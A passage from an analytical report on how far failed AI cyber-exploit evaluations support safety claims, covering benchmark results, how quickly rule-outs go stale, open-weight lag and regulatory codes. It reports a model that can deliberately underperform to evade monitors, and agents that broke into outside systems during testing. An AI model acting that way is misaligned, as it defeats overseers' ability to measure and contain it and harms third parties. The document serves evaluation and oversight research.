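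Scores on CyberGym, the easier task in the table, gave no sign of an unusual jump either. They rose 16 points from Opus 4.5 (51%) to Opus 4.6 (67%), and another 16 points to Mythos Preview (83%), but only the second rise came with a ninetyfold increase in Firefox exploits.

Outside tests of Sol were even less helpful for predicting that the next model, Astra, would solve two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe vulnerabilities that Sol found, and that Sol cost as much per success as GPT-5.5 or slightly more. Someone extrapolating from those results would have expected little improvement from Astra.

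Progress can also stall partway through an exploit chain. In ExploitBench's standard set-up, Opus 4.7 built primitives inside the V8 sandbox but never escaped it. If evaluators treated every such result as a sign that the next model would build full chains, they would raise many false alarms.

Good measures of partial progress would probably have stopped an evaluator from assuming that full chains were years away, though they would not have shown which model would build one first. An evaluator who saw one model produce reliable primitives would have had good reason to test the next model directly instead of assuming that it would also fail to build a full chain.

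### How long does a negative result stay useful?

The dates from 2026 give a rough idea of how suddenly a missing capability can appear. For each negative result, the table shows how much time passed before the same developer reported a result that surpassed it.

| Negative result | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 rarely turns bugs into exploits (March) | Mythos Preview writes a four-bug browser exploit (April 7) | About a month |
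| OpenAI rules out Critical for Sol (July 9) | OpenAI cannot rule it out for Astra (August 7) | 29 days |
| OpenAI rules out Critical for Sol (July 9) | OpenAI rates Astra Critical (September 1) | 54 days |
| Mythos Preview fails to exploit the Linux kernel remotely (April 7) | Developers fix the bug behind Anthropic's remote Linux attack (October 15) | At most 191 days |

The Linux case shows that even a thorough negative result can become outdated within about six months. Mythos Preview had scanned the kernel several thousand times and found bugs that an attacker could trigger over the network, but Linux's layers of defence stopped it from exploiting any of them.

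These examples probably make negative results look shorter-lived than they usually are, because the table includes only results that later models overtook. It leaves out, for example, the failure of both Sol and Astra on Irregular's Elite challenges.

Other delays make the true lifetimes shorter than the table suggests. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 and published the results on December 1, so they were more than two weeks old at publication. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, the details of a vulnerability can stay secret for up to 135 days after the company reports it. A developer may therefore know for months that a negative result is out of date before anyone outside the company can check.

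A sensible rule is that a negative result about a developer's best model expires when the developer's next major model is ready for testing, which in these cases took one to two months. Testing on a fixed schedule can be too slow. Mythos Preview was announced only 147 days before Astra was rated Critical, so an evaluator who tested every six months could have missed both jumps.

Negative results may also become less trustworthy even at the time of testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers push Astra to evade the company's monitors, it can deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. OpenAI does not report that Astra does this on its own. If a future model did, evaluators might mistake a hidden ability for a missing one.

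### When open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models follow a different timetable, because people outside the leading companies can use them without the developer's safeguards. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models using Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this result in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23.

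Six to seven months before October is March or April 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so the estimate includes dates before and after the jump. It therefore cannot show whether GLM-5.3 resembles Opus 4.6, which rarely wrote exploits, or Mythos Preview, which wrote them routinely.

AISI had warned in July that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jumps. The lag also depended on the test. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on narrow tasks and by almost seven on simulated networks. AISI had made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the real lag may have been somewhat shorter.

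The estimated lag is shorter on general benchmarks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on December 3, about half of Epoch AI's figure for cybersecurity. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is newer than GLM-5.3, so recent progress may explain part of the difference.

Direct tests are more informative than an average lag. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI gave Firefox security fixes to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that the model built working one-click exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the work as autonomous. The published fixes indicated where the vulnerabilities were, so the task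 was easier than finding a zero-day. Still, an open-weight model had done useful exploit development nine months after the release of Opus 4.6, which had almost always failed at it.

Low prices can partly make up for lower ability. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. If attempts are independent and the attacker can recognise success, a model that fails most of the time may still be good enough.

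If the six-to-seven-month lag holds, an open-weight model will match the Astra of September 2026 in March or April 2027. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027. If today's best open-weight model fails a test, that is therefore only weak evidence that the open-weight models attackers will have next spring would fail it too.

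## What safety claims can such failures support?

Evaluators draw very different conclusions from the same failed test. The table lists five of these conclusions from weakest to strongest, with the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Do failures on easier tasks supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed this test | Records that show what stopped each attempt | Yes |
| It is unlikely to build a full chain alone within a stated budget | Clear failure at steps that every chain needs, or failed attempts at the chain itself with that budget | Partly, and best for weak models |
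| It gives experts little help with a full chain | Trials in which experts work with and without the model | Rarely |
| It cannot build a full chain | Reason to think that no route, tool or budget would be enough | No |
| The developer's next models will not build one soon | A forecast of how fast the missing skills will improve | No |

The last claim concerns models that nobody has tested, so it could be false even if the other four were true.

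### The evidence behind each claim

Even the claim that a model failed needs checking, because a filter may have stopped it or a tool may have broken. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires developers who sign it to give regulators at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples would usually expose a common problem but could easily miss a rare one. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of ExploitGym's tasks, so five random runs would include at least one timeout about 89% of the time. GPT-5.4 refused 4% of the tasks, so five runs would include a refusal only 18% of the time.

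A claim about what a model can do alone becomes testable once it includes a budget. XBOW spent about $40,000 on AI for its Chrome chain, a realistic sum for a serious attacker. Suppose an evaluator repeatedly gives a model $40,000 of computing to attack Chrome without human help. Five straight failures, costing $200,000, would show with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than half the time. Showing that it succeeds less than 5% of the time would take 59 straight failures, costing about $2.4 million. Both calculations assume independent attempts. Direct attempts alone are therefore an expensive way to show that success is very unlikely, but clear failures at necessary steps that are cheaper to test can provide some of the evidence.

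A model's failures when it works alone are weak evidence about how much it helps an expert, as XBOW's chain showed. A better test would compare the hours experts need for the same work with and without the model. The European Commission lists such "human uplift studies" among its examples of evaluation methods. Studying a whole chain this way would be impractical because the experts without AI might need months, but studying one stage, such as turning a known bug into a primitive, might take days. Without such a study, an evaluator can only guess. A model that can barely trigger a known bug probably adds little to a browser expert's skill, but it might still save the expert hours of reading code or writing tools.

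No set of failures shows that a model cannot build a full exploit chain, whatever the method or budget. "Cannot" is harmless shorthand for a tiny probability when the model is very weak, but it is misleading for a stronger model because readers will take it to cover expert help and large budgets that nobody tested.

A failed test is only the starting point for a claim about future models, which also needs a forecast. Under the EU code, developers must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Anthropic once tried to build a forecast into its tests by requiring a sixfold buffer for further scaling. It dropped the number in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough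 to predict the right buffer with confidence.

### What makes a rule-out stronger

The best tasks are steps that every chain requires, such as escaping the renderer sandbox. An attacker who starts without a bug must also find one. OpenAI tests part of this skill with SEC-Bench Pro, a set of 183 known bugs in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. According to OpenAI, the model receives the vulnerable source code, the relevant file locations and the broad type of bug, and must write an input that triggers it. If a model fails nearly all of these tasks even when it knows where to look, it is unlikely to find its own zero-day in either engine. It might still exploit a bug that someone else supplies, or find one in another part of the browser.

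How far a model falls short matters as well as how often it fails. Claude Haiku 4.5 built no primitives for any of ExploitBench's 41 bugs. If those bugs were a random sample, it might still be able to build one for up to 7% of similar bugs. At that rate, an attacker who could choose among 20 bugs would have a 77% chance that at least one was within the model's reach. The count of zero is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Haiku's result on the easier step of triggering the bugs is better evidence, because it triggered only 5 of the 41. Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 and also built no primitives until it was coached.

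Testers also need a version of the model without refusals, the tools an attacker would use, and enough time for the model's results to level off. Even developers testing their own models do not always manage this. In a 2024 review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason in writing. It thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. Readers could judge that risk for themselves if testers published which methods they used and which they left out.

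Two kinds of test remove much of the need to infer full-chain capability from failures on easier tasks. In one, the model attempts a full chain on its own, with a budget that matches a serious attacker's. In the other, experienced exploit developers use the same model, choosing targets and redirecting the work. An AI developer needs the first test to support a claim about autonomy and the second to support a claim about misuse by skilled people.

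A rule-out needs an expiry date, but a short deadline can make tests less thorough. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its assessments from three months to six for this reason. In 2026, however, new models made some negative results out of date within one or two months. A list of events that trigger a retest can deal with this better than a fixed date. The list might include a new model, further training, a much better scaffold, or a report that someone has used the model to build part of a chain. Goemans and colleagues similarly propose a protocol for revising the safety case when circumstances change.

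A trigger is much less useful for an open-weight model. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively take such a model offline, because other people can copy and redistribute it. If a better scaffold appears a year later, the developer can withdraw the safety claim but not the model. The original rule-out therefore needs a wider margin to allow for years of improvements by other people.

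### One claim, rewritten

Suppose a developer writes: "The model failed our pwn challenges, so it cannot build browser exploits." The evidence is one attempt at each of 40 challenges with the public filters on, in which the model solved 3. (These results and the later ones in this example are invented.)

A sceptical reviewer would object to nearly every part of the sentence. The model solved some of the challenges, and nobody has checked how many of its failures were refusals. Pwn challenges are not a step in browser attacks, so the developer has to explain why failing at the first predicts failing at the second. "Browser exploits" could mean running code in an unprotected JavaScript engine or completing a full chain, which is far harder. The developer also says "cannot" without specifying a budget, a date or a limit on human help. On this evidence, the developer can claim only that the model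 solved 3 of 40 challenges under those conditions.

A better claim need not cost much. The developer could remove the filters and refusals, repeat each challenge ten times, and then run the model on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5's attempts there cost $51 on average, so three attempts at each of the 41 bugs would cost about $6,300. If the model did badly, the developer could write:

> In November 2026, version 1.0 of the model solved 5 of 40 pwn challenges in ten attempts at each, with its refusals and filters removed. Given the patches for 41 known V8 bugs, it triggered 4 and built no exploit primitives. Coaching and twice as many turns made no difference. The developer therefore estimates a less than 2% chance that this version could build a full chain against a current version of Chrome without expert direction and with up to $40,000 of computing. The developer has not tested how much the model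 helps experts. This conclusion expires on March 1, 2027, or earlier if the developer releases a successor, trains this version further, or learns that anyone has built an exploit primitive with it.

The reviewer could accept this without believing that pwn challenges predict much about browsers, because the argument now depends mostly on the V8 results. The pwn score still serves as a check on the V8 test. If the model had solved 35 of the 40 challenges but then triggered almost no V8 bugs, the reviewer should suspect a fault in that test.

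The weakest step in the argument is extrapolating from attempts that cost about $51 to a budget of $40,000, nearly 800 times as much. The developer can defend this step by pointing out that extra turns made no difference, and could test it further at little cost with a few much longer runs on the easiest bugs. The 2% figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, but outsiders can later count how often such judgements were right.

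The same wording would be unacceptable for a model that performed like GPT-5.5, which triggered 27 bugs and obtained primitives for 13. Such a model has passed the early steps, so the developer would have to test it on the full chain.

### What the EU code requires

Signing the code is voluntary. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it.

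The code's requirements for elicitation are unusually specific. Developers must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are assessing. They must also give testers suitable access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing budget for long and repeated runs. Testers also need engineering support to find software faults and refusals that lower the scores. The European Commission considers at least 20 business days suitable for most evaluations.

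These provisions address most of the ways in which a test can understate a model's capabilities, but they let developers write the scenarios. A developer that considers only amateur attackers has to match only their abilities, and it may be unable to match those of governments if it includes them. The code discourages developers from considering only amateurs because its definition of cyber risk covers both lower barriers for attackers and greater harm from sophisticated attacks.

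Developers must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The last factor gives the events of 2026 some regulatory weight, because a developer who rules out a capability must now consider how accurate earlier rule-outs were. The code requires the margin to be appropriate but does not specify its size.

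In each model's report to regulators, the developer must name the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold, and must update the report if one of them occurs. New tools or more computing power during use can also require an update. Reports on a developer's most capable models generally expire after six months even if nothing has triggered an update. A new model ordinarily needs its own full assessment before release, so the six-month limit matters mainly for existing models that people learn to use better.

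The code also allows a version of the inference that OpenAI made from Sol to Terra and Luna. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already completed a full assessment, and can then skip some steps, including outside evaluation. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences, on lightweight benchmarks of both general ability and the specific risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm.

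This is sounder than reasoning from a low score alone, because it compares the model with one that has been tested more fully. But it has the same weakness as OpenAI's inference from Sol, because it depends on the reference model's assessment being right. If the reference model loses its status as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

### What the companies' frameworks require

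OpenAI has put part of the burden of proof on anyone claiming that a model is safe. In December 2025, Axios quoted the company as planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" of cyber capability. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI applied the same caution to the next level, Critical, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached it. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, began monitoring all agentic use of it, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

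This approach lets a developer act on a few days of worrying results instead of waiting for proof of a dangerous capability. It is also ambiguous, because nobody can completely rule out a capability and OpenAI has not published how much doubt it will accept. In July, it treated Sol's failure in VulnLMP as "evidence against" a Critical rating and found that evidence sufficient. Outsiders cannot tell how much closer to success Sol would have had to come for OpenAI to decide otherwise.

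The GPT-5.6 card labels ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro "informational", so results on them have no set threshold for High or Critical. Those rules may soon change. The card links to version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated on April 15, 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August.

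Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, effective July 8, 2026, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyber skills. A model could therefore build full chains without crossing any of the policy's thresholds, although Anthropic does test for cyber skills and publish the results.

The policy does contain a useful principle for inability arguments. Under Anthropic's recommendations for misaligned AI, a developer's case may "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the case should include other evidence, such as monitoring and restrictions on what the AI can do. Anthropic has already had to make this change in another area. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but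 wrote that confidently ruling out that level of capability was "becoming increasingly difficult". It had already promised sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on the rule-out alone.

Of the three companies, Google DeepMind bases its safety claims most directly on negative results. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a model that reaches none of the dangerous capability levels poses an acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities" for severe harm. Cyber attacks are one of the areas with such a level. To guard against error, the company tests with suitable scaffolds and computing power and sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level as a safety buffer.

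When progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may test more often or change the thresholds. It can also raise a threshold that a model has crossed if it judges that the model is still far from danger. That may be sensible when the original threshold was too low, but a company under pressure to release a model could misuse this option. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version of the framework an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

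### The case for testing on real targets

Heelan argues that CTF challenges, artificial bugs and old vulnerabilities reveal little about whether a model can find and exploit zero-days in hard targets. He wants AI companies and government institutes to test models on those targets and publish how many tokens they used and how many exploits they got. He adds that zero exploits would be an acceptable result as long as the number of tokens was very large. A reader could then compare the token spending with what an attacker could afford.

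His own experiments show that a more realistic test can be cheap. In January 2026 he gave agents based on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, and asked them to write exploits under various defences. Together they produced more than 40. A run with Opus 4.5 that used the full limit of 30 million tokens cost about $30. The hardest task took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50, or about $150 counting the other agents he ran in parallel.

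Heelan warns against reading too much into this, because the engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex. Opus 4.5 solved four of his six QuickJS scenarios, but in Anthropic's later test, the newer Opus 4.6 almost always failed to exploit Firefox's engine. Success on QuickJS would have poorly predicted success on a browser, which supports his view that evaluators should test models on the browser itself.

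OpenAI and Anthropic have since done part of what Heelan asked. VulnLMP used real browsers, and Anthropic reported that it failed to exploit the Linux kernel remotely and gave the number of scans. But OpenAI did not publish the token count, which he considers essential.

Direct tests take work as well as computing power, because someone has to verify the results and report any new bugs to the software's maintainers. The tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during cyber evaluations. According to eWeek, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during cyber testing.

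### When screening is enough

Cheap tests let evaluators reserve direct testing for the models where it is needed. In a hypothetical example, evaluators have 100 models, 10 of which could build a chain, and a direct test costs $200,000 per model. The table compares two rules for skipping the direct test.

| Rule | Models that skip the direct test | Money saved | Capable models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
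| Skip after any low score (60% of incapable models and 8% of capable ones) | 55 | $11.0 million | 0.8 |
| Skip only after clear failure at the lowest stages (30% and 1%) | 27 | $5.4 million | 0.1 |

The stricter rule saves half as much money but misses one eighth as many capable models. It is the better choice if evaluators put the expected harm from a missed model at more than about $8 million.

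False alarms also do harm. A developer who wrongly treats a weak model as dangerous delays its release or adds safeguards that get in the way of legitimate users. In cybersecurity, those users include people who repair software, so a delay can hurt defenders too. But a disruptive precaution can be justified. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, and 25 days after the announcement it rated the model Critical.

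The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* reasonably treats such arguments as good evidence of safety for systems with low enough capabilities. Confidence in them should fall as scores approach a danger threshold, because small errors in the test or the threshold then matter more. Developers of stronger systems also need to show that their safeguards work.

Screening on easier tasks is enough for full chains when a model fails the earliest steps by a wide margin, testers have removed its refusals, and extra computing does not help. A developer should also test full chains directly if the model can build exploit primitives, if its predecessor came close to completing a chain, or if the model was trained specifically on exploits.

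By this standard, ExploitBench's results would have justified skipping a direct test for Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M2.7, which triggered only five and six bugs respectively. Kimi K2.6 would have needed at least a second, better-run test. GLM 5.1 built primitives for three bugs, so it would have needed a direct test, and because it is an open-weight model, that test would have had to happen before release. About six months after those results appeared, GLM 5.1's successor, GLM-5.3, was turning published Firefox fixes into working exploits.
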